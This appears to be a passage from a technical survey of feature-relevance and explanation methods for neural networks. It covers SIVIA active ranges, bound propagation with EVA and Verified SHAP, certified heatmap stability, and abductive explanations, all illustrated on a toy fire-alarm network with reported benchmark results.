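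Cutting the range into pieces reduces the error. For x3 in [0, 0.5], the calculation gives [0, 0.5], which is exact. For x3 in [0.5, 1], it gives [0.5, 1] − [0, 0.5] = [0, 1]. Together they give [0, 1] instead of [−0.5, 1]. Cutting each half in two gives [0, 0.75]. In general, a piece of width w that lies above 0.5 gives [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w], so halving every piece halves the remaining error.

In *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) compared interval arithmetic with sampling by scoring the parameters (weights and constants) of a small network. They let 16 parameters vary at once, cut the range of one into 50 pieces and measured how much this narrowed the output intervals. With interval arithmetic, parameters that had no effect scored zero. When they instead estimated each output interval from 200 to 800 samples, some of these parameters seemed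 to matter, because the samples missed the extreme outputs and made the interval for each piece look narrower than it was. They advise against the sampled version for models with more than five inputs. Samples are less likely to miss the extremes when only one feature varies.

### Finding the active range with SIVIA

The method of Adam and Likas starts from a required output interval and works backwards to the feature values that produce it. These values form the feature's active range, with the other features fixed. To find it, they use SIVIA (set inversion via interval analysis), an algorithm that Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, describe for finding all the parameter values of a model that fit a set of measurements. For one feature, SIVIA starts with the whole range and repeats these steps:

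1. Use the inclusion function to compute an output interval for the current piece.
2. If this interval lies entirely inside the required interval, mark the piece as active.
3. If the two intervals don't overlap, mark the piece as inactive.
4. Otherwise, mark the piece as undecided if it is narrower than a chosen width ε. If it is wider, cut it in half and return to step 1 for each half.

The table shows every step for the alarm's dial at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a required output of [0.8, 1] and ε = 0.1. The second ReLU is always 0 here, so the output interval is exact.

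| Piece of x3 | Output interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Cut in half |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | Inactive |
| [0.5, 1] | [0.5, 1] | Cut in half |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.5, 0.75] | Inactive |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.75, 1] | Cut in half |
| [0.75, 0.875] | [0.75, 0.875] | Cut in half |
| [0.875, 1] | [0.875, 1] | Active |
| [0.75, 0.8125] | [0.75, 0.8125] | Undecided |
| [0.8125, 0.875] | [0.8125, 0.875] | Active |

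The true active range is [0.8, 1]. SIVIA proves that [0.8125, 1] is active and that no value below 0.75 is. With ε = 0.001, it takes 21 interval calculations and leaves an undecided piece less than 0.001 wide.

Jaulin and Walter point out that a random sample or a grid can always miss a small region, whereas SIVIA accounts for every part of the range. SIVIA can also handle several inputs varying at once, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Jaulin and Walter consider it realistic for fewer than about ten. Adam and Likas therefore vary one feature at a time. Unlike contextual importance, their method needs the network's weights.

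### Turning the active range into a score

Adam and Likas define the relevance of a feature as

R = 1 − (length of active range) / (length of whole range).

The active range can consist of several separate pieces, in which case their lengths are added together. For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1) with a required output of [0.8, 1], the dial's active range has a length of 0.2, so x3 scores 0.8. Every value of x1, x2 or x4 keeps the output at 1, so the four scores are (0, 0, 0.8, 0). With a required output of [0.5, 1], which covers every output that sounds the alarm, x3 scores 0.5 and the rest still score 0.

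Adam and Likas count undecided pieces as outside the active range when they compute R, which can make the score slightly too high. In the table above, the active pieces have a total length of 0.1875, so R = 0.8125. If the undecided piece were all active, R would be 0.75. The true score must lie between these two numbers, so SIVIA also provides a guaranteed error margin.

Adam and Likas read a short active range as strong relevance, because the prediction puts a strict limit on the feature's value. A longer range means weak relevance, and one that covers every value means null relevance. They set no threshold between strong and weak. By this reading, both smoke detectors are null at (1, 1, 1, 1), although the alarm needs one of them. A null score from varying one feature doesn't prove that the feature is irrelevant, as a later section explains.

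The formula gives R = 1 whenever SIVIA finds no active piece, but this can happen for two reasons. Adam and Likas therefore add two rules:

- If some pieces remain undecided, R = 1. They assume that a few isolated values of the feature produce the required output.
- If no piece remains undecided, R = 0. No value of the feature can produce the required output.

A score of 0 under the second rule can mislead, because it can mean either that every value of a feature gives the required output or that none does. At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), the detectors limit f to 0.6, so no position of the dial brings f into [0.8, 1] and x3 scores 0. Yet the dial can still silence the alarm, and its contextual importance is 0.6. The second case can't occur if the required interval contains the instance's own output, since the active range then includes at least the feature's present value.

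The first rule can fail because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of outputs. At (0.5, 0, 1, 1), f is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 for any value of x3 from 0.5 to 1. With a required output of [0.5, 1], x3 should score 0.5. But for a piece of width w in this part of the range, interval arithmetic gives [0.5 − w, 0.5 + w], which always extends below 0.5. SIVIA therefore leaves the whole upper half undecided, however small ε is, and the rule gives x3 a score of 1. The length of the undecided pieces would reveal the error, so users should report it with the score.

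### Iris flowers and handwritten digits

Adam and Likas tried the method on a network with two hidden units, trained on the Iris dataset of 150 flowers from three species. They scaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and required an output of at least 0.8 for the flower's species. For one versicolor flower, the scores were:

| Feature | R | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.249 | Weak |
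| Sepal width | 0 | Null |
| Petal length | 0.695 | Strong |
| Petal width | 0.210 | Weak |

The output stays above 0.8 for any sepal width, but for only about 30 percent of the possible petal lengths. Petal length was also the most relevant feature for all three species in this network. In a second network with eight hidden units, both sepal measurements had zero relevance for every setosa flower, but they were more relevant for virginica than in the smaller network.

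The smaller network misclassified only the 84th flower, a versicolor that it labelled as a virginica. For the versicolor output, each of this flower's four values lay outside its feature's active range. This happens with any misclassified flower, because each search includes the flower itself, whose output is outside the required interval. Adam and Likas's conclusion that each value is incompatible with the other three therefore applies to every misclassified flower. The locations of the active ranges are more useful, because they show which single changes would have corrected the prediction.

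In another test, Adam and Likas added two features with random values to the dataset and retrained the network. The random features had no relevance for most flowers but some relevance for a few. Adam and Likas suggest that those few lie near a decision boundary. The network may also use the random values slightly, since training doesn't force their weights to be exactly zero.

The largest test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network had 100 hidden units and classified 96.90 percent of the test images correctly. Adam and Likas ran SIVIA separately for each of the 784 pixels and drew the scores as a heatmap. Many of the high scores were on the strokes of the digit and along their edges, but some were away from the digit, and Adam and Likas do not explain why.

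The choice of required interval may be part of the reason. For an image with an output of v, Adam and Likas required an output in [v, 1], so even a tiny drop in probability counted as leaving the interval. Suppose that brightening a black background pixel lowers the probability from 0.995 to 0.9949. Only the pixel's present value then keeps the output in the interval, so the pixel gets the highest possible score of 1, although its contextual importance would be 0.0001.

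Adam and Likas did not compare their scores numerically with those of any other method and left this to future work. Their experiments show that the method runs on small networks and gives plausible results, but they do not show that it finds relevant features better than a gradient or occlusion does.

### Why the two scores disagree

Contextual importance depends on how far the feature can move the output, and R depends on what share of the feature's values move it out of the required interval. Suppose an output is 0 in the lowest 1 percent of a feature's range and 1 everywhere else. The feature can move the output over its full range, so its importance is 1, but R is 0.01 because 99 percent of the feature's values are active. If instead the output rises steadily from 0.781 to 0.801 over the feature's range and the required interval is [0.8, 1], the importance is 0.02, but R is 0.95 because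 only the top 5 percent of values are active.

The importance is more useful for checking whether a sensor fault could change the decision, because a single bad value is enough. R is more useful for judging how much a value can vary before the decision changes, provided that all values in the range are about equally plausible. If the lowest 1 percent of the range contains half the real cases, an R of 0.01 badly understates how often the feature matters.

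Changes of scale also affect the two scores differently. Suppose that incomes run from $1,000 to $100,000 and the predicted class stays the same above $10,000. Measured in dollars, R is 0.09. If the network receives the logarithm of income instead, R is 0.5, although the predictions are identical. Contextual importance is the same in both cases because the possible outputs are the same. Changing the scale of the output can change contextual importance but not R, as long as the user converts the required interval too. For example, the earlier drop in the margin from 10 to 6 gives an importance of 0.0024 if the output is the probability, but 0.2 if the output is the margin and its full range is −10 to 10.

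Both scores depend on the range over which the feature varies. If the training data contain only dial settings between 0.6 and 1, and the software takes its range from them, the importance of x3 at (1, 1, 1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.4. With a required output of [0.5, 1], R falls from 0.5 to 0, so the dial gets the same score as the unconnected thermometer. An outlier can raise importance by stretching the range. If people will act on the score, it is safer to set the range by hand from the values the feature can physically or legally take.

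R depends just as much on the required interval. When Adam and Likas allowed the iris network's output to vary by only 0.0001, the active ranges shrank and the scores rose, in some cases to 1. The natural choice is the interval in which the predicted class stays the same, such as [0.5, 1] for the alarm. With a stricter interval, R measures what it takes for the network to stay confident, so a feature that can't change the class can still get a high score.

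Varying one feature over its whole range also produces unrealistic inputs. Främling argues that this isn't a problem if the model's output stays within its normal limits, as a class probability always does. The altered alarm g = f + ReLU(x4 − x3) is a counterexample. It matches f on all the real data of the earlier example, and its output never leaves [0, 1]. But at (1, 1, 1, 1), turning down the dial x3 alone leaves g at 1, because the added term rises by as much as f falls. The importance of x3 is 1 for f and 0 for g. Främling also suggests using only samples close to the training data, which would avoid such cases but would leave little room to vary one of two features that always change together.

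Active ranges for single features can't be combined. At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), either detector can fall to 0.2 without stopping the alarm, but if both do, f drops to 0.4 and the alarm stops. Ranges that hold for several features at once are usually smaller. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) computed such ranges for a network that predicts heart attacks, and for some pairs of features they shrank to a line or a single point.

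## Guaranteed bounds when many features vary at once

Varying one feature at a time can't show that the two smoke detectors back each other up. SIVIA can vary several features together, but its computing time grows exponentially with their number. Bound propagation avoids this growth by passing a whole set of inputs through the network in one calculation. It returns lower and upper limits guaranteed to enclose every output the set can produce, though the limits may be too far apart to be useful. Engineers developed it to prove that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's decision. Two methods, EVA and Verified SHAP, use it to compute relevance scores.

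### Passing limits through a layer

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum. To find the smallest possible sum, the software multiplies positive weights by the lower limits of their inputs and negative weights by the upper limits:

lower limit = W⁺ × lower inputs + W⁻ × upper inputs + b,

where W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the constants. Swapping the lower and upper inputs gives the upper limit. ReLU then applies to both limits, and the results go to the next layer.

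Suppose that all four inputs of the fire alarm network lie in [0.4, 1]:

1. The first ReLU receives x3 and returns [0.4, 1].
2. The second unit has weights of −1, −1 and 1 for x1, x2 and x3. Its smallest sum is 0.4 − 1 − 1 = −1.6 and its largest is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its ReLU returns [0, 0.2].
3. The output is the first ReLU minus the second, which gives [0.4 − 0.2, 1 − 0] = [0.2, 1].

The true range is [0.4, 1]. The lower limit is too low because interval arithmetic again lets x3 take two values at once.

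Linear bounds reduce this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For each unit, the software keeps two linear functions of the inputs instead of two numbers. One function is never above the unit's output, and the other is never below it. ReLU needs an approximation only if its total z can be either negative or positive. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) is never below ReLU(z), and neither 0 nor z is ever above ReLU(z).

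In the example, the second ReLU is at most (z + 1.6)/9, where z = x3 − x1 − x2. Therefore

f ≥ x3 − (x3 − x1 − x2 + 1.6)/9 = (8x3 + x1 + x2 − 1.6)/9.

This method combines the two x3 terms before substituting any numbers, so x3 can't take two values at once. The smallest value of the last expression is 0.27, which is closer to the true minimum of 0.4 than the 0.2 from intervals. The method is exact for a network that is linear throughout.

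CROWN is a widely used version that starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Early versions needed a new derivation for each type of network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated these derivations, much as training software automates gradients.

### EVA: holding features still

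Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, used these limits to build a relevance score. They let every feature move within a radius ε of its present value and ask how far a rival class could overtake the predicted class c. They call this the adversarial overlap:

AO = largest value of (score of a rival class − score of c) over all permitted changes.

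Nobody can try every change, so EVA replaces AO with an upper limit: the highest upper limit among the rival classes minus the lower limit of c. If this number is below zero, no permitted change can alter the predicted class. The relevance of a group of features is then

EVA = (limit on AO when all features may move) − (limit on AO when the group stays fixed).

A group of features is relevant if fixing its values makes the classifier's decision much harder to change. Computing each score takes two rounds of bound propagation, but the first round is the same for every group.

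For the alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), let the score of "no alarm" be 1 − f. AO is then 1 minus twice the smallest possible f. With a radius of 0.6 and inputs limited to [0, 1], every feature lies in [0.4, 1] and the smallest f is 0.4, so AO = 0.2. If x3 stays at 1, changing the detectors can lower f only to 0.8, so AO falls to −0.6 and x3 scores 0.8. If x1 stays at 1 instead, lowering x3 can still reduce f to 0.4, so x1 scores 0.

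These scores use exact minimums. The table shows how they change when computed with the limits from bound propagation instead. The scores for x2 equal those for x1.

| Type of limit | Lower limit of f | x1 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The detectors' scores in the first two rows come entirely from loose limits. Fixing x1 removes some of the looseness, and EVA counts this as relevance. Each limit on AO is guaranteed, but an EVA score is the difference between two upper limits, so it can be higher or lower than the true drop in overlap.

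The radius affects the scores even more. With exact limits, the score of x3 rises to 1 at a radius of 0.5 and then falls to 0 at a radius of 1, where every feature can take any value from 0 to 1. If x3 stays on, the two detectors can still drop to 0 and silence the alarm, and if one detector stays on, x3 can do the same. Fixing a single feature can't guarantee the decision, so all four features score 0, including x3, the dial that the alarm can't work without. Scoring pairs of features solves this. Fixing x1 and x3 together lowers AO from 1 to −1, for a score of 2, while fixing x1 and x2 still scores 0. A user who sees only zeros should try a smaller radius or larger groups before concluding that no feature matters.

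### How EVA performed

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods, scoring the cells of a 12 by 12 grid instead of single pixels. The table gives EVA's result first and the best other result second. Deletion and insertion change pixels in order of their scores, and fidelity measures how well the scores of a group of pixels predict the effect of changing that group.

| Dataset | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) |
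|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.089 / 0.185 | 0.736 / 0.633 | 0.428 / 0.378 |
| CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | 0.164 / 0.171 | 0.290 / 0.326 | 0.352 / 0.157 |
| ImageNet, large photographs | 0.070 / 0.051 | 0.289 / 0.285 | 0.048 / 0.154 |

EVA was clearly best on the digits and had mixed results on the larger images. It was also fast on small networks, taking 1.3 seconds to produce 500 explanations for MNIST and 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10. Greedy-AS, which searches for damaging changes by trial instead of bounding them, took 335 and 4,618 seconds. Greedy-AS did slightly better than EVA on a robustness test, but that test uses the same kind of search as Greedy-AS.

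Fel and colleagues also compared several ways of computing the limits on MNIST. A combination of three techniques gave the tightest limits and the best scores on every test, with a fidelity of 0.428 compared with 0.222 for plain intervals. They conclude that tighter limits give better explanations, but one linear technique gave much tighter limits than plain intervals and still did slightly worse on all four measures of explanation quality.

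The ImageNet network was too large for any bounding method except plain intervals, so EVA ran the first part of the network on random samples of changed images and recorded the lowest and highest value of each unit in the second-to-last layer. It used bound propagation only from there to the output. Random samples usually miss the extremes, so this version of EVA gives no guarantee about the original image. It also took about 65 seconds per image, compared with 12 for RISE.

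Even when the guarantee holds, a map may not help its reader. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution methods helped people find biases in simple cases but did little for real users in complex ones.

### Verified SHAP: splitting the coalitions

Shapley values don't have EVA's problem with substitutes, but exact calculation requires the output for every coalition, meaning every set of features that can be present. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use bound propagation to deal with many coalitions at once. For feature i, the method works as follows:

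1. Put all coalitions without i into one group.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the contribution v(S with i) − v(S) that hold for every coalition S in the group.
3. Multiply the limits by the group's weight and add up the results over all groups. The sums are guaranteed limits on the Shapley value.
4. If the limits are too far apart, take the group that adds most to the gap, choose a feature j, and split the group into coalitions with j and coalitions without it. Return to step 2.

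Suppose the splits so far have settled s features for a group, with r of them present and the rest absent. The group's weight is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)],

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. This is the share of all feature orders in which the r present features come before i and the absent ones come after it. The software never has to list the coalitions in the group.

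For x1 in the alarm, with zeros as the baseline, exact limits on the contribution give:

| Groups of coalitions | Weights | Contribution of x1 | Shapley value of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Without x3 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| With x3 | 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1/2] |
| Without x3 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| With x3 and x2 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| With x3, without x2 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 |

The first split is on x3. Without the dial, a detector adds nothing, so this split settles half the total weight. Splitting the other half on x2 settles the rest, and the upper and lower limits meet at 1/6, the value found earlier from the six orders. The method never had to split on x4, so three groups covered all eight coalitions. Splitting on x4 first would have left the limits at [0, 1], so the choice of feature affects the running time.

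In practice, the limits start out wider than in the table, because plain intervals give [−1, 2] for the first row, although they match the table after the first split. The software also has to turn the on-off choice for each feature into a range, so it lets each feature vary between its baseline value and its value in the instance. This range includes partly present features, which no coalition contains. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that allowing these in-between values widened the limits very little.

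The method always reaches the exact value, at the latest when every group holds a single coalition. It can stop much earlier because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and linear bounds are exact wherever the contribution is linear throughout a group.

### How far the exact values reach

In one test, Verified SHAP explained the score that a convolutional network for classifying handwritten digits gave to "4" on an image of a 2. An 8 by 8 grid divided the image into 64 superpixels, which gives 2^64 coalitions, more than 10^19. After 25 seconds, the bounds were tight enough to show which parts of the image counted for or against a 4. Verified SHAP computed all 64 exact values in 34 seconds.

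Boetius and colleagues attribute this speed to finding that the output is constant across many coalitions. The zero baseline probably helped. Zero is black in these images, so switching a black superpixel on or off changes nothing. Much of a digit image is black, so the calculation may have involved far fewer than 64 features.

The tests on tabular data better reflect ordinary use. They used a marginal value function with 100 background rows, and the table gives median times for ten instances. ExactSHAP enumerates every coalition. "Within 10 percent" means that the midpoint of the bounds differs from the true value by at most 10 percent of the network's output.

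| Dataset | Coalitions | ExactSHAP | Verified SHAP, within 10 percent | Verified SHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 2^16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 2^20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 2^22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 2^23 | Out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 2^25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 2^27 | Out of memory | 37 s | Not in 600 s |
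| Breast cancer | 2^30 | Out of memory | 49 s | Not in 600 s |
| Annealing | 2^38 | Out of memory | 269 s | Not in 600 s |
| Sonar | 2^60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not in 600 s |

Up to about 20 features, listing every coalition is faster than Verified SHAP. Between 22 and 25 features, Verified SHAP gave exact values that ExactSHAP could not compute on the same hardware. Above 25 features, it gave only bounds. If 60 scores add up to roughly the network's output, they average under 2 percent of it, so bounds with a 10 percent margin can identify a few dominant features but can't rank the others. The margin shrinks with more computing time, and for one Sonar instance it was 1.13 percent after 400 seconds.

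The method failed to reach even the 10 percent margin on three datasets: hepatitis C (28 features), lung cancer (56) and online news (58). Sonar has 60 features but took 13 seconds, so the number of features doesn't determine the difficulty. The difficulty depends on how many splits it takes before the network becomes nearly linear within each group. The width of the first limits predicts this well. Across the networks tested, its correlation with the number of groups needed was 0.956, with both on a logarithmic scale. A user can therefore run one round and stop if the limits are very wide.

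All the networks were small by current standards. Most of those for tabular data had two hidden layers of 8 to 64 units, and the main Mushroom network had a single layer of eight. Size alone may not make the method too slow, though. On the Mushroom data, running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, in networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. These networks probably learned similar decision boundaries, so the result may not hold where larger networks learn more complicated functions. Smooth activation functions can also slow the method down. Computing exact values took 670 seconds for a Mushroom network with tanh units and 25 seconds for one with ReLU units, although the method came within 10 percent in under 20 seconds for both.

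Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so they are not always the best choice. In one comparison, standard CROWN ran out of memory on every network. The team chose CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. On Sonar, CROWN-IBP reached a margin of 1.13 percent while plain intervals were still at 28.77 percent. α-CROWN, which optimises its linear bounds, gave tighter bounds for each group but got through fewer groups in the same time, and finished at 1.37 percent. Plain intervals reached exact values fastest on the smaller problems, where the software had time to split many times.

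### Testing the sampling estimators

Exact values for larger problems let researchers check the estimators used in practice. Earlier tests mostly used decision trees or networks with few features. Boetius and colleagues ran several estimators 100 times each on neural networks and measured their errors.

LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, as in earlier tests on trees. TreeMSR, the tree-based form of RegressionMSR, was more accurate relative to the other two on some datasets than on others. This weakens the case for using RegressionMSR by default for neural networks, even when a hundred evaluations per feature are possible. LeverageSHAP is the safer option when the result can't be checked. The comparison did not include OddSHAP.

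No estimator matched the accuracy of Verified SHAP before running out of memory. Single runs took only a few seconds each, but one run doesn't show how far off its scores may be. Repeating KernelSHAP 100 times to measure its spread took 346 seconds on the Mushroom data, where Verified SHAP computed the exact scores in 25. On the credit default data, the repeats took 123 seconds, slightly less than the exact calculation. Most users need fewer than 100 repeats, so sampling is still faster for a rough answer. Verified SHAP is worth the time when a decision depends on a small difference between two scores.

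The method guarantees that its calculation is correct for a given baseline, but not that the baseline suits the user's question. It proves that the Shapley value of x1 is exactly 1/6 with a baseline of (0, 0, 0, 0), and 0 with a baseline of (0, 1, 0, 0), in which the other detector is always on. It also cannot correct for background rows that produce impossible inputs. Similarly, EVA's limits hold for every change within the chosen radius, but that radius may not contain the changes the user cares about.

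### Certified stability of heatmaps

The methods above bound the network's output, but others guarantee that the explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey summarise attacks on gradient maps and Grad-CAM in which a nearly invisible change to an image greatly alters the map but hardly affects the prediction. These attacks exploit jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, like the one that occurs when x1 rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and all the relevance moves from the detectors to the dial.

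Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify single pixels for any scoring method:

1. Add random noise to the image 100 times and compute a heatmap for each copy.
2. In each heatmap, label the top K percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. If statistics show with high confidence that a pixel gets the same label in more than 75 percent of noisy copies, certify that label. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

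A mathematical theorem turns this share into a guarantee. A certified label can't change as long as the total change to the image has a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the required share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of this length spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image alters each value by less than a tenth of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The certificate is therefore strict but covers very small changes. It also applies to the averaged, two-level map, and not to the original heatmap or its numerical scores.

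The team certified 12 methods on five image classifiers. For maps at full image resolution, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP came second, while the other methods that use backward passes had almost none. Removing the pixels certified as important also lowered the class probability fastest for RISE and LRP.

But a stable map can be useless. A method that ignored the image and always highlighted the top left corner would get a perfect certificate. Plain gradients at the last layer of one network produced almost the same grid pattern every time, so nearly every pixel kept its label. In a test with four pictures side by side, these maps were no better than chance at picking out the right one.

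Instability isn't always a fault of the scoring method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual measures of instability largely ignore differences in the network's own outputs, and so may reveal a weakness of the network rather than of the scoring method. The alarm example supports this objection, because its gradient jumps where the function bends sharply, and a score that didn't jump there would no longer be the slope.

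Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead test stability by masking all but the highest-scoring features and checking whether the prediction stays the same when they unmask up to r of the other features. In one photograph, the network recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the patches that LIME selected, but unmasking three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

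An explanation is "hard stable" if no such addition changes the prediction. The "stability rate" is the share of additions that leave it unchanged. Suppose an explanation of the alarm keeps only x3, the one feature with a nonzero gradient. With zeros elsewhere, the network predicts "no alarm". There are four ways to add at most one feature. The prediction stays the same after adding nothing or x4 but changes to "alarm" after adding x1 or x2, so the rate is one half. If the explanation keeps x1 and x3, the network predicts "alarm" whichever other features are added, so the rate is 1.

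Earlier certificates of hard stability required averaging the network's outputs over random masks, and they applied only to the averaged network. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, these certificates cover at most 1/(2λ) added features. Covering just two features means hiding three quarters of the input on average, which makes the classifier noticeably less accurate.

Jin and colleagues instead sample sets of features to add to the explanation and count how often the prediction stays the same. To estimate this rate within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, they need ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, regardless of the number of features. For an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, that is 738 network calls. On image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from gradient methods, and all of them were more stable than a random selection of features.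 On a language model, the methods were hard to distinguish by stability.

Sampling can also support a statement close to hard stability. If 59 random additions all preserve the prediction, then with 95 percent confidence at most 5 percent of all additions would change it. If an explanation keeps 49 of an image's 196 patches, there are about 530,000 ways to add one to three of the others, so up to about 26,000 additions could still change the prediction.

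## Finding features that are enough to fix the decision

Sampling can show that exceptions are rare, but it cannot rule them out. The logical approach of Shih, Choi and Darwiche, which looks for sets of features that fix the predicted class, can. These sets can also show that either of the detectors x1 and x2 can substitute for the other.

### Sufficient sets and changing sets

Let v be the instance, c its predicted class and κ(x) the class that the network gives to an input x. A set of features S is sufficient if

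for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A sufficient set of features is minimal, and is called an abductive explanation (AXp), if no feature can be dropped without making the set insufficient. The fire alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1) has two such sets, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. When x1 and x3 are 1, f = min(1, 1 + x2) = 1 for every value of x2. The dial x3 isn't sufficient alone, because f is 0 when both detectors are 0.

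A set T can change the class if

there is an input x with xi = vi for all i outside T, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal changing set, meaning that removing any feature from it leaves a set that is no longer a changing set. The alarm also has two CXps, {x3} and {x1, x2}.

Each kind of set determines the other. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) explains that a minimal sufficient set contains at least one feature from every minimal changing set, and that removing any feature would break this property. The reverse also holds. If a sufficient set shared no features with a changing set, all the features in the changing set could move and the class would change. The changing sets {x3} and {x1, x2} therefore give both sufficient sets, each made up of x3 and one of the detectors. Algorithms that list all the sets rely on this rule.

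### The greedy algorithm

To find one minimal sufficient set, the usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed at its value in the instance and goes through the features once:

1. Free the next feature, so that it can take any value.
2. Ask a verifier whether any values of the free features can change the class.
3. If they can, fix the feature again. If they can't, leave it free.

For the alarm, in the order x1, x2, x3, x4, this gives:

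| Feature tried | Features now free | Can the class change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | No, f stays at 1 | Leave x1 free |
| x2 | x1, x2 | Yes, if both are 0 | Fix x2 |
| x3 | x1, x3 | Yes, if x3 is 0 | Fix x3 |
| x4 | x1, x4 | No | Leave x4 free |

The result is {x2, x3}. Trying x2 before x1 gives {x1, x3}. One pass through the features is enough because freeing more features never makes the class harder to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier must still be fixed at the end.

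An exact verifier turns the network into equations. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) write each ReLU's input as a − s, where a and s are nonnegative and a binary variable forces one of them to be zero, so a is the ReLU's output. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies the equations, matches the fixed features and is assigned a different class. If it proves that none exists, the set of fixed features is sufficient. Bound propagation is faster but can be inconclusive. When it is, the algorithm has to keep the feature, so the set it returns is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

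A minimal set can be larger than the smallest sufficient set. Suppose the alarm also has a panic button, x5, that sounds it whatever the other inputs are. With everything on, {x5} is sufficient. But if the algorithm tries freeing x5 first, it succeeds, because the alarm still sounds without the button, and it ends with a larger set containing a dial and a detector.

### From fixed values to ranges

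The statement "x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 guarantee the alarm" does not cover a detector reading of 0.9. Izza and colleagues therefore widen each fixed value into the largest range that keeps the guarantee, and call the result an inflated explanation. For the alarm, x1 and x3 can each lie anywhere in [0.5, 1]. Unlike the active ranges described earlier, these ranges allow the features to vary at the same time, and any combination of values inside them sounds the alarm.

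In their example, a grade depends on the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz, exam and homework marks. A student who gets 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project receives a B. The inflated explanation is that a quiz mark of at most 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B, whatever the other two marks are. The quiz mark has to stay low because a higher one could raise the grade to an A.

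Izza and colleagues widen a range by moving one end a small step at a time, running the verifier after each step, and stopping at the first failure. Larger steps need fewer checks but can leave the range narrower than necessary. Lowering x1 from 1 in steps of 0.1 takes six checks to find the limit of 0.5. Steps of 0.3 take only two, but the second check, at 0.4, fails, so the range stops at 0.7. On random forests with 100 trees, computing an inflated explanation took 7 seconds on average over 38 datasets, and 144 seconds on the slowest.

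Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the steps with optimisation. Their first method, Onestep, uses the solver to find the nearest value of a feature at which the class can change. It needs one optimisation for each end of a range and can't overshoot. Izza and colleagues had already suggested binary search, which would find an end to within a thousandth of the range in about ten checks, so the old method's problem with step sizes was partly avoidable.

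A second problem is that widening the first features fully limits how far the later ones can be widened. At (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1), f is 0.6 and a sufficient set needs both detectors and the dial. Onestep lets x1 fall to 0.2, and then x2 can't fall below 0.3. The second method, Twostep, at first keeps only part of each range, for example half, and widens all the ranges fully in a second round. It lets x1 fall to 0.225 and x2 to 0.275, so the explanation also covers small drops in x2.

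The table shows results for networks with one hidden layer that had as many units as there were features. Coverage is the average number of cases in the dataset that fall inside an explanation's ranges, including the explained case. Twostep initially kept a quarter of each range.

| Dataset | Features | Cases | Seconds, Onestep / Twostep | Coverage, Onestep / Twostep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood transfusion | 4 | 748 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 149.6 / 157.8 |
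| Banknotes | 4 | 1,372 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 25.2 / 33.3 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 0.34 / 0.52 | 1.46 / 2.52 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.94 / 4.02 | 1.01 / 1.01 |

Rocha Filho and colleagues highlight a gain in coverage of up to 72.6 percent. That gain was on the glass data, where it means each explanation covers about one more piece of glass. With 34 features, the ranges covered almost nothing except the explained case. The team compared only the two new methods with each other and did not run the stepwise one.

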